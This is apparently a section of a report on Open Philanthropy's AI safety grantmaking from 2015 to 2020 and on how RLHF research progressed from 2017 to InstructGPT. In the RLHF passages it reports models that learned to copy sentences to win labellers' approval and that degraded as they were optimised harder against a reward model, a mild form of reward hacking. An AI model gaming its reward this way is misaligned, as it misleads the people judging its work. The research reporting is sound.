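The Open Phil AI Fellowship supported doctoral students in AI and machine learning. Open Philanthropy awarded $1,245,000 to the first class in May 2018 (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*), $2,325,000 to the 2019 class, and $2.3 million to the 2020 class. The total of about $5.9 million was the largest direct investment in training during the period and slightly more than CHAI received. The fellowship funded promising people broadly, and some of them worked on machine learning questions other than safety.

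A much smaller programme tried to get people into safety work faster. In June 2018 MIRI received $150,000 to pay stipends to programmers and other technical people considering a career change. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, MIRI believed the money would make it easier for recipients to leave their jobs and work on safety full-time. The programme was close to what critics say the field needed, and it received about an eighth of one per cent of the money in the table.

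Berger's 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving dates the first $250,000 grant to MATS to 2019. The training programme, which later grew substantially, was then a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. But Open Philanthropy lists two grants for the Stanford initiative, for $1.5 million and $630,000, and the earliest grants connected with it date from 2021. The money may have gone through another organisation, as some later MATS funding did, or Berger may have the year wrong. Until someone identifies the grant, its date rests on his recollection, so the grant is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy was funding before 2020. The table omits it, and including it would raise the total by 0.2%.

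### OpenAI and CSET

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) instead announced $30 million in general support and a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. He and one other board member would oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

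Open Philanthropy said its general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It expected that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and thought a close relationship with a leading laboratory would let it respond to many possible futures, whereas a particular line of research might suit only one. OpenAI had other substantial income, so the grant would not make it too dependent on a single donor.

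OpenAI could spend general support on any of its work, most of which at the time aimed to advance the state of the art in AI. Counting all $30 million as alignment spending therefore overstates what alignment researchers received. The grant is better seen as a way to gain influence over OpenAI, and critics still argue about whether that influence was worth having. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

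The grant does show that staff could commit a large sum quickly when they were convinced. They approved it less than a year after Karnofsky warned that AI might not receive much money for a long time, and it was almost five times the table's total for 2016.

CSET was the other exception. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to set it up under Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that demands for government action would become more frequent if AI kept advancing quickly. It adds that national security officials often focused too much on staying ahead technologically, which could make accidents and arms races more likely. Open Philanthropy thought good advice might reduce this danger, and that Matheny combined government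 experience with an unusual concern about the risks of new technology. It made the grant large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment.

Open Philanthropy also feared that the grant might be premature, either because nobody yet understood advanced AI well enough to give useful advice or because attention from security officials could lead to harmful early regulation. It made the grant anyway, so it was willing to risk $55 million on speculative policy work when it trusted the person in charge. It had tolerated less uncertainty about MIRI's research in 2016.

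Whether CSET belongs in a total for AI safety depends on the definition. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* includes any work that the funder thinks may improve the outcome of transformative AI, whether or not the people doing it have that aim. CSET studied AI and national security in general, focusing on the countries that most concerned American policymakers. This work may well have helped to prevent catastrophe, but it was not a substitute for technical research, so someone who complains that too few people were working on alignment in 2019 can reasonably leave CSET out.

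### What reached independent alignment research

Without OpenAI and CSET, the grants in the table total $30 million over six years, or $5 million a year. About $26 million went to MIRI, CHAI and the fellowships. The remaining $3.6 million went to FLI's grant round, FHI and BERI, which also supported policy research and general running costs. If the true total was close to the upper estimate of $160 million, removing the two big grants would leave about $73 million, or $12 million a year. That is a generous ceiling, because it includes any other policy grants that Open Philanthropy filed under AI and assumes that the funder made no further AI grants in 2021.

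Grants in the table to recipients other than OpenAI and CSET did not grow steadily. They came to $6.1 million in both 2016 and 2017, fell to $1.4 million in 2018 and reached $5.2 million in 2019. Including the missing smaller grants would smooth these totals somewhat, and the grantees were still spending earlier multi-year awards. But the grants that can be counted don't show the rapid expansion before 2020 that one might expect from a funder that had made AI a major priority in 2016. Most of the growth in the total came from grants to OpenAI and CSET.

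### The other donors

Musk's $10 million gift to FLI was larger than all of the Open Philanthropy commitments listed in the table through the end of 2016 combined. He made no later gift of that size to independent safety research. Peter Thiel, an early supporter of MIRI, seems to have stopped giving to the field after 2015, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

Tallinn was the steadiest of the allied donors and began funding BERI's grants programme in 2017. His grantmaking reached $15–20 million a year only in 2021, after he made a pledge in 2020 and the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum rose steeply. By then he gave mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017, started making grants more regularly in 2018 and by 2020 was giving increasingly to individuals. This made it useful to researchers without an institution, who are hard for a large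 foundation to find, but the sums were small.

Individual donors mattered most to MIRI. Blake Borgeson gave it $300,000 in 2016, more than half of what Open Philanthropy gave it that year. In 2017 rising cryptocurrency prices made some of its supporters rich, and several of them donated. These donations are hard to plan around because they depend on markets unrelated to the research. Funding from regular supporters could also be unpredictable. MIRI had expected $600,000 from BERI in early 2020 and received half of that.

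Open Philanthropy dominated by then. In April 2020 MIRI announced new grants of $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, $300,000 from BERI and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made Open Philanthropy's share 95%. Its grant initially included $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to let Open Philanthropy direct some of his giving. Open Philanthropy expected about $5 million a year from him at first, for all its longtermist causes. It later dropped the partnership, and other funders covered his part of the MIRI grant. The allied donors gave the field some variety, but they could not have made up the difference if Open Philanthropy was cautious.

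### How outside estimates compare

Published estimates of spending across the whole field differ mainly because they count different things. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2020), by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that donors connected with effective altruism spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. That falls between the $60 million in commitments the table gives for that year and the $26 million it gives when large grants are spread over several years. The estimate excludes what companies spent on their own safety teams.

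In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, Ord estimated that the world was spending between $10 million and $50 million a year on reducing risks from AI. That range fits nearly every way of counting the spending. The low end would cover little more than MIRI, CHAI and a few similar groups, while the high end could also include CSET, the companies' safety teams and academic work that Open Philanthropy did not fund.

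Farquhar's method gives lower figures because it would count only the part of OpenAI's $10 million a year that paid for safety staff. The estimates are consistent with each other and suggest that philanthropists were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on AI safety by 2019, with well under half going to independent technical research.

### In proportion

80,000 Hours put Open Philanthropy's total giving at about $260 million a year around 2019. The AI commitments in the table for that year equal 23% of this, or 10% if the OpenAI and CSET grants are spread over their terms. The lower figure better reflects AI's place in the organisation's work. It also fits what Open Philanthropy wrote when explaining the CSET grant, that AI still received less each year than global health or scientific research, even with the new think tank included.

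Good Ventures lists eight grants for criminal justice reform in September and October 2019, worth about $4 million together. One of them gave $3 million to a group in Texas, more than MIRI received that year for two years of work. The same list has about $19.5 million for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics and biological weapons. (It contains two nearly identical entries for this, which look like the same grant recorded twice.) Two months are too short to represent a budget, and the CSET grant had been far larger than any of these. But the list shows that other causes could regularly use grants of ordinary size, while AI giving depended on a few exceptional ones.

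The value of the couple's fortune moved with Facebook's share price, but it was roughly $10 billion over the period. The $115 million in the table is 1.2% of that over six years, or about 0.2% a year. The upper estimate of $160 million would be 1.6%. At a 5% return, $10 billion earns $500 million a year, about 26 times the average yearly commitment to AI. The donors could easily have given several times as much to alignment research, so a shortage of money cannot explain why they gave so little. The reason must be what they thought the money would achieve, how many staff they had to spend it, or what else they wanted to fund.

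Companies working to make AI more capable were planning to spend far more. OpenAI later said its leaders realised in early 2017, around the time of Open Philanthropy's grant, that they would need billions of dollars a year. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, more than six times the upper estimate of Open Philanthropy's AI commitments over all six years. But much of that money was for computing power, while most alignment groups at the time mainly needed money for salaries. At the $300,000 per researcher that Farquhar assumed for company laboratories, another $10 million a year would have paid for about 33 people, almost three times as many as the four main technical groups had at the end of 2016.

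## 2015–2020: The reasons they gave for not spending more

Open Philanthropy explained its pace at the time in yearly reviews, grant write-ups and a few long posts on strategy. It gave five main reasons for not spending more on AI safety: there were too few people to do the work, it had too few staff to find and assess grants, its advisers doubted the most established research programme, careless grants could do harm, and money saved might do more good later. These documents are better evidence than later recollections because they predate ChatGPT. But they are a funder's public account of itself, and its grantees were among the readers.

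### Too few people

Many people in effective altruism at the time called AI safety "talent-constrained", meaning that it lacked suitable researchers more than it lacked money. Open Philanthropy responded by trying to build the field. Dewey (2017), its programme officer for the subject, explained the reasoning in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He thought things were much more likely to go well if whole professional fields had worked on transformative AI for years, with their members criticising each other's ideas, than if it arrived somewhat by surprise when few people had spent their careers thinking about it. Field-building also let the funder track how the field grew and which grants seemed to help, whereas nobody could rerun history to learn which grants had prevented a catastrophe.

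Dewey thought academic machine learning already had people with the right skills for technical research. But students needed professors to supervise them, professors needed interested students, and both needed workshops where they could agree on which questions mattered. He was much less sure about AI strategy, where no academic discipline combined geopolitics, the history of technology and a working knowledge of machine learning. He admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field", and described its grants there as scattered and experimental.

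However, underfunding can itself cause a shortage of people. Salaries, fellowships and computing time draw machine learning researchers into safety research, and a field that offers few of these will attract few applicants. Dewey's account supports this for technical research. He said that skilled people existed, that interesting them had been easier than he expected, and that philanthropic money could directly help. Yet in 2017 he was still only planning a fellowship for doctoral students, although Karnofsky had listed fellowships in May 2016 among the kinds of grant he wanted to make.

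Open Philanthropy's 2016 write-up on MIRI also fits poorly with the idea that more funding couldn't add researchers. Open Philanthropy expected its support to increase the total number of safety researchers, generally without drawing them away from places where they would do more good. MIRI's director had in mind a larger budget that would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. Open Philanthropy kept its grant small for reasons other than a lack of people to hire.

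Still, it takes years for funding to produce new researchers. A doctorate often takes about five years, so a student who started in 2016 would have finished around 2021 and supervised others only after that. Dewey's team also spent a lot of time with each professor, because its interests were unusual and hard to explain. Larger budgets in 2016 could have brought in more people who were already trained, but they could not have produced a generation of experienced supervisors by 2020. The shortage was real in any given year, and earlier spending could have made it smaller. The argument for earlier spending is weaker for AI strategy, where Dewey didn't know whom to pay.

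### Too few grantmakers

At the start of 2016, Open Philanthropy said it was short of management capacity. It decided to increase its giving that year and do little hiring. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported that recommended grants had risen from under $20 million to over $100 million while the team had barely grown. He wrote that the organisation could "fairly easily" raise the total further, but he chose to hold staff and giving roughly steady in 2017 because he first wanted a better way to divide money between causes and a smoother grantmaking process.

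The same review makes it hard to blame the low AI total on a simple lack of staff. By Open Philanthropy's count, it recommended about $11 million for AI in 2016, compared with a bit over $21 million for biosecurity, about $20 million for criminal justice reform and about $15 million for farm animal welfare. (The AI figure is higher than the large grants listed earlier for that year, partly because it includes $2.4 million for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a university research centre.) Dewey worked on AI full-time and several others, including Karnofsky, gave it part of their time, while the biosecurity officer only arrived mid-year. But $16 million of the biosecurity money went to one established institution, the Center for Health Security. AI safety had no institution of that size to fund, so each dollar for AI took more staff time.

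Later reviews show how the organisation grew. The totals in this table include grants to GiveWell's recommended charities.

| Year | Total recommended | Hiring that year | Plan for the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Over $150 million | Little | No focus on growth in programme staff or giving |
| 2017 | Over $190 million | Some operations and communications staff | Hiring a major priority, giving roughly level |
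| 2018 | Over $170 million | Five researchers, plus operations staff | Smaller research hiring round, no major growth in giving |
| 2019 | Over $200 million | Three researchers, plus operations staff | Hiring a low priority |
| 2020 | Over $200 million | Staff for operations, programmes and research | Searches for programme officers in new, mostly "near-termist" causes |

Open Philanthropy found hiring difficult. Karnofsky made it a high priority in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, and the search for research analysts took most of 2018. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he reported that the search had produced five full-time researchers, but that the trial programme for candidates had been harder to run than he had hoped and he didn't intend to repeat it on that scale. The new researchers' main task was to examine the beliefs behind the funding, such as the belief that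 transformative AI might plausibly arrive by 2036, and few of them were hired to find AI grants.

Critics can reply that the funder chose the size of its staff. A donor with roughly $10 billion can pay for more grantmakers, but in most of these years Open Philanthropy decided in advance not to expand much. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky described an organisation of over 40 people that had handled 311 grants in a year, with a median of 13 days between recommendation and payment, so it could evidently process grants quickly once someone had found them. He still made hiring a relatively low priority for 2020.

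Open Philanthropy had some reason to hire slowly. Senior staff had to select and train every recruit, so fast hiring would have used up their already scarce time, and poor grantmakers might have done more damage than slow ones. These reasons explain a gradual start better than they explain the plans for 2017 and 2020. Open Philanthropy could also have asked outside experts to choose more of its technical grants. It had relied on an expert panel in the 2015 Future of Life Institute round, and Karnofsky said he wouldn't have joined that round if his own non-technical staff had been choosing the grantees.

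### Doubts about MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI was small mainly because of the 2016 review of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy's advisers found the results mostly unimpressive and doubted that solving the problems MIRI had chosen would be crucial for making AI safe. The review was serious, but it had gaps that mattered more later.

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour results by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another new employee would contribute. That is a sensible way to judge the value of extra funding, though it may have left out some of the group's best work. One of the five results was an early version of logical induction. No outside academic reviewed it, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. The work helped MIRI win its larger grant a year later. The advisers also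 had almost no work to judge from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, which it had announced only that May.

All five results belonged to what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", theoretical work on how a powerful system could reason and act dependably. The funder called its judgement of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative", and the wider field did not settle the question in this period. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still called such work one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

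But even if the reviewers were right about MIRI, their verdict was a reason to look for other groups or start them. Open Philanthropy had some idea of what it wanted instead, since its advisers suspected that safety research would go best alongside cutting-edge AI research, as at the top laboratories. It supported such work at universities, beginning with CHAI. In 2017, by Karnofsky's account, three technical safety grants totaling $6.5 million went to MIRI, a Berkeley AI group and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford. MIRI received $3.75 million, leaving about $2.75 million for the two university groups.

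The doubts about MIRI explain why one grant was small, but not why total spending was low. The best comparison is with CSET, which Open Philanthropy helped create because it wanted a policy institution that didn't exist. It set up nothing as large for independent technical research before 2020. A critic who objects to this has to say who would have run such a laboratory. Amodei and Christiano were two obvious candidates, and both were working at OpenAI by 2017. It is unknown whether a large offer would have persuaded either to leave earlier.

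### Fear of doing harm

Karnofsky worried in 2016 that it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good. He thought efforts to publicise AI risk could lead to exaggerated media coverage, and he believed some coverage was already exaggerated. Such coverage could lead to premature regulation, which might hold back useful systems that posed little danger, or drive research underground or abroad. AI researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. Even paying people to study misuse of AI could backfire, since they would have an incentive to draw attention to their subject.

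He also feared that backing projects leading AI researchers hadn't accepted would give technical safety research a bad name. MIRI was one example. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that people would associate them with MIRI.

By 2020 the funder was still unsure which policies would help. Berger and Oehlsen quote a post from that year by Luke Muehlhauser, who now directs its work on AI governance. He asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks, or increase them by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He raised a similar question about speeding up AI in general, which might make politics more cooperative through faster growth but would leave less time to develop and test safeguards. A funder has good reason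 not to spend heavily on promoting a policy if it can't tell whether that policy makes catastrophe more or less likely.

None of this was much of a reason to spend less on research. Muehlhauser's questions needed answers, and Dewey argued in 2017 that the field should train full-time strategy experts because nobody yet knew what to do. Karnofsky took a similar view of regulation. He thought there was already a risk of premature rules, so he was interested in funding independent analysts, even if they only argued against regulating for the foreseeable future.

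Fear of speeding up AI affected Open Philanthropy less than one might expect. An audience member asked Dewey whether the funder should try to slow AI down until safety work caught up. He answered that it had no good way to do so, and that safety researchers needed fairly capable systems to study. By then Open Philanthropy had made its grant to OpenAI, accepting the risk of speeding up AI in return for influence.

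Reputation was a more practical constraint, because people read meaning into a grant whatever the funder writes about it. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that a grant to Fed Up, a campaign about American monetary policy, had led to unfounded speculation about the funder's motives. He found it helpful that Open Philanthropy could point to many other grants in less confusing areas. Open Philanthropy could have done the same in AI, where a larger and more varied set of grants would have made each one look less like an endorsement. Karnofsky also wrote that such problems were very rarely overwhelming and that he wouldn't reject a grant because of them alone.

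### Better giving later

Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes, so Open Philanthropy had to decide how fast. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) set a yearly budget of 5% of the available capital. American private foundations have to pay out at least that share, and it was close to the couple's expected investment return, so spending at this rate would keep their capital roughly constant. Open Philanthropy planned to spend faster once it had enough staff and knowledge to choose well. Until then, a grant also had to look clearly better than giving the same money in cash to some of the world's poorest people.

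A year later, Karnofsky replaced the comparison with cash by a harder question, about how much good the "last dollar" would do. He meant the dollar that the donors would eventually give if they saved it now. He imagined four developments that might reveal much better uses for billions of dollars, and one of them was that AI or biosecurity might need far more money. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be

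1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

Suppose that in such a case the last dollar did five times as much good as a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities. Even if the saved money were worthless in every other case, its expected value would be 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times that of giving it to those charities. Karnofsky meant the numbers only as a rough illustration and described his conclusion as very tentative and unstable.

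This was an argument for giving less to GiveWell's charities and saving some of the money for causes such as AI. It was not a reason to turn down a good AI grant in 2016. The budget wasn't a reason either, since five per cent of the couple's fortune was about $500 million and Open Philanthropy's recommendations for 2016 came to a little over $150 million. Karnofsky confirmed that giving was well short of the limit. He said the obstacle for AI was that he hadn't yet seen many good opportunities.

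Open Philanthropy's wish to spread its money among different moral outlooks can't explain the low spending either. Karnofsky didn't want to put everything into unconventional causes, because he worried that he might be badly mistaken in a way he couldn't see. But in January 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to devote at least half of its capital to improving the long-term future, including work on AI, and about 10% to "straightforward charity". Its spending on AI was far below any limit implied by that split.

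Another concern was that other donors would stop giving if Good Ventures always filled a charity's whole funding gap. GiveWell therefore recommended that Good Ventures provide only half the funding for many of the opportunities GiveWell rated above cash transfers. But by GiveWell's reasoning, this concern mattered less where other donors were unlikely to give, and in 2017 Dewey still saw few other funders entering AI safety.

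Patient philanthropy, as one general case for waiting is often called, is the view that donors should invest their money and give it much later. In *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later*, Wiblin (2015) discussed the common reply that good done today compounds. He credited Christiano with observing that the benefits of something like a cash transfer may grow very fast at first, perhaps by 20% in the first year, but that this growth has to slow down, because otherwise a few small gifts would soon account for all the good in the world.

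A short calculation shows why the slowdown favours waiting. Let *b*(*n*) be the total benefit of a dollar *n* years after someone gives it, and let *r* be the yearly return on an invested dollar. By some later year *H*, a dollar given today has produced *b*(*H*). A dollar invested for one year and then given has produced (1 + *r*) × *b*(*H* − 1). Waiting a year is therefore better if

1 + *r* > *b*(*H*) / *b*(*H* − 1).

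The delayed gift also gets the fast growth of its first year, so waiting a year loses only the growth in year *H*. If *H* is a century away, that growth is probably slow, and a 5% return can exceed it. This assumes that an equally good opportunity will still exist a year later.

For AI safety, *H* is roughly the year when transformative AI arrives. If that is ten years away, the calculation depends on how fast a grant's benefits are still growing in the tenth year. If the grant trains researchers who then train others, its benefits could easily be growing by more than 5% a year then. Ord made a similar argument in 2014, when he said that people should do the work that helps a field grow first. Funders who wait are also assuming that someone else will keep the field alive, or that it can start quickly when the money comes.

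A funder can also keep its money invested and still give a field some security. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Timing of philanthropy* points out that a donor can commit to several years of support, so that a charity can plan on money it hasn't yet received. Open Philanthropy did this for some grantees, and doing it more widely would have let more groups hire while most of the money stayed invested.

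### How much depended on timelines

The case for saving depended most on timelines. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy thought its giving might not peak for ten years or more, which would be 2028 or later. Karnofsky's twenty-year window ended in 2036. On that schedule, if transformative AI arrived within the window, the funder would have at most eight years of peak giving first, and perhaps none. Yet Dewey said in 2017 that his colleagues increasingly thought they could make the biggest difference if timelines were short, and that they judged grants largely by their usefulness in that case. A large reserve made sense for the roughly 90% of cases in which transformative AI came later, but it did little for the short timelines Dewey was trying to prepare for.

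The advisers' firmest objection to MIRI's theoretical work applied if AI arrived soon, so short timelines strengthened the doubts about MIRI. A funder who expected AI soon had more reason to hurry but less reason to fund the group most ready to take its money. This made finding or creating alternatives more urgent.

Researchers were scarce whatever the timelines, but the best response to the shortage depended on how soon AI would arrive. Doctoral students were a natural investment if AI was decades away, but if it was ten years away, retraining experienced engineers might have produced useful work sooner. Dewey argued that doctoral students were among the best choices even on the ten-year timeline, because they already had many of the necessary skills.

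Some of the fears of harm also depended on timelines. Regulation is more likely to be premature if dangerous systems are far off, but an exaggerated news story can damage a field's reputation at any time. Muehlhauser's doubts about which policies would help didn't depend on when AI would arrive, although having less time to test safeguards would matter more if AI was close.

A shortage of grantmakers slows a funder down whatever its AI timelines are. It was also the constraint Open Philanthropy could do the most about, and the shorter its timelines were, the more it stood to lose by delaying hiring.

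## 2017–2022: Whether alignment research lagged and whether money would have helped

More grantmakers would have helped only if they could have found useful research to fund. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, is the best test of whether they could have, and of whether that research would have mattered by the time of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions, and OpenAI's papers from 2017 to 2022 are detailed enough to show what slowed the work down.

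The table lists the main advances in language models alongside the alignment results from the same years. It gives model sizes in parameters, the numbers a network learns during training.

| Year | Capabilities | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Google researchers introduce the transformer (June) | OpenAI and DeepMind train simulated robots and game-playing agents on human comparisons (June) |
| 2018 | OpenAI releases its first GPT model (June) | DeepMind researchers propose reward modelling as a research agenda (November) |
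| 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters (February) | OpenAI applies RLHF to a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters (September) |
| 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (May) | OpenAI applies RLHF to summarisation, with up to 6.7 billion parameters (September) |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November) | OpenAI describes InstructGPT, which applies RLHF to GPT-3 at full size (March) |

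Alignment researchers had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) before anyone had built the language models that now depend on it, but their experiments then lagged behind the largest models in size. In 2019 OpenAI tried RLHF on a model about half the size of its largest, and in 2020 on one 26 times smaller than GPT-3. It published results for a model as large as GPT-3 about 22 months after GPT-3 came out.

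### How RLHF works

People find it easier to choose between two responses than to give each one a consistent score, so RLHF starts from comparisons. A separate network, called the reward model, learns to predict which response a person will choose. If it gives responses A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), it puts the chance that the person prefers A at

P(A over B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

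Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The language model then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without any restraint, this would push the language model towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from its original behaviour, and train it on the adjusted reward

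*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)].

Here *ρ*(*y*|*x*) is the original model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*, *π*(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the model in training, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1 and a response has become 100 times more likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points, which a better score has to offset.

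### From simulated robots to GPT-3

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that training on human judgements could be cheap. Its agents learned eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without seeing the score. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, usually within five seconds.

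With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. They did less well on the Atari games with 5,500 comparisons, and in one game the agent never got past the first level. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function. The computing for an Atari run cost about $25. The human labour for 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

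It took more than two years to get from there to a published result on a language model. Christiano had hoped to finish one in the first half of 2018. A colleague helped him build a prototype in mid-2017 on an older kind of network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher, started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure while other people at OpenAI were developing GPT-2. Christiano later estimated that his schedule had been about 2.5 times too optimistic. More engineers might have shortened the infrastructure work. But nobody had a good language model in 2017, so a safety grant could not easily have bought one.

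*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the first language results, which were mixed. Labellers chose the best of four continuations of a book passage. From only 5,000 such choices, GPT-2 learned to write in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86–88% of the time.

The summarisation model was trained on 60,000 choices by labellers, and the training went wrong. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers seem to have judged accuracy by checking for copying. Labellers liked the summaries from a program that copied the first three sentences even better than the model's. On the Reddit task,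 OpenAI's researchers agreed with the labellers' choice among four summaries only 46% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

The team fixed this largely through better management. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), they gave labellers detailed training, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their work. They also collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to control. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other.

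A model with 1.3 billion parameters learned from about 65,000 comparisons to write summaries that people preferred to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate examples, the figure was 43%. The reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter version took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one GPU, a chip commonly used to train AI, for 320 days. Collecting the data took thousands of hours of labelling and a lot of researchers' time. None of this needed a new theory, and a well-funded team could have done more of it.

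Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of training harder against the reward model. The summaries improved at first, then got worse. Eventually, a higher score from the reward model predicted that people would like a summary less. This is a mild version of the reward problem that Karnofsky described in 2016.

The method reached GPT-3 at full size in 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages:

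- GPT-3 first learned from demonstrations of good responses, using about 13,000 prompts.
- Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave the reward model between 6 and 36 comparisons to learn from.
- The model then went through reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts.

People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what the user wanted. On tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT still followed most harmful instructions, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, it was more toxic than GPT-3. It also tended to accept false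 premises, and offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

### Who paid, and what "lag" can mean

Researchers at OpenAI or DeepMind ran all four experiments, and the number of authors per paper rose from six in 2017 to twenty in 2022. None of them worked at MIRI or at a university safety centre. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI may have paid for some of this work, but nobody can trace how much.

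A lack of money probably doesn't explain OpenAI's delay in applying RLHF to GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day), while training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, about 60 times as much. Christiano thought the 2020 summarisation work had made the method nearly ready for products, but the InstructGPT paper came out 18 months later. OpenAI's customers got some improvement sooner, from earlier versions trained only on demonstrations. The rest of the delay probably came from a shortage of people and OpenAI's priorities. A donor could have trained people for OpenAI to hire, or used its influence there, but it couldn't have given an outside group the full GPT-3 model.

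Critics who say that alignment "lagged" may mean that no method existed, that nobody had applied the method to the newest models, or that the method would fail on more capable ones. A method for getting language models to follow instructions had existed since 2017. The dates show a delay in applying it to the newest models, which ended eight months before ChatGPT was released.

The more serious worry is whether RLHF will work on more capable systems. It depends on people telling good outputs from bad ones, which they may not be able to do when a system is much more capable than they are. The InstructGPT team acknowledged that it was not directly addressing problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but it considered RLHF a building block for several proposals to address them, including the agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). *Open Problems and Fundamental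 Limitations of RLHF* points out that Christiano himself called RLHF a "basic solution", meant to make work on harder problems easier. In 2022 researchers still had no proven way to supervise an AI whose work people couldn't check. This lag matters most for preventing a catastrophe, but it is also the one where it is hardest to judge how much extra money before 2020 would have helped.

### How many people worked on it

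Nobody took a regular census of safety researchers. McAleese collected other people's estimates for the years after Farquhar's 2016 count, then made his own. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the number of technical researchers at about 30 in 2017, and the news site Vox reported about 50 in 2020.

| Year | Technical safety researchers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | About 12, in four groups | Farquhar |
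| 2017 | About 30 | Todd |
| 2020 | About 50 | Vox |
| 2022 | About 100 | Todd |
| 2022 | About 300 | McAleese |
| 2025 | About 600 | McAleese |

The two figures for 2022 differ largely because McAleese counted independent researchers, academics and people in training programmes, while Todd counted about ten groups of about ten people each. So the apparent sixfold growth from Vox's figure to McAleese's is partly due to a change in who was counted. Todd's own figures slightly more than tripled in five years. Even McAleese's count may be too low in places, since it mostly covers organisations known for AI safety and leaves out some academics who work on it under another name.

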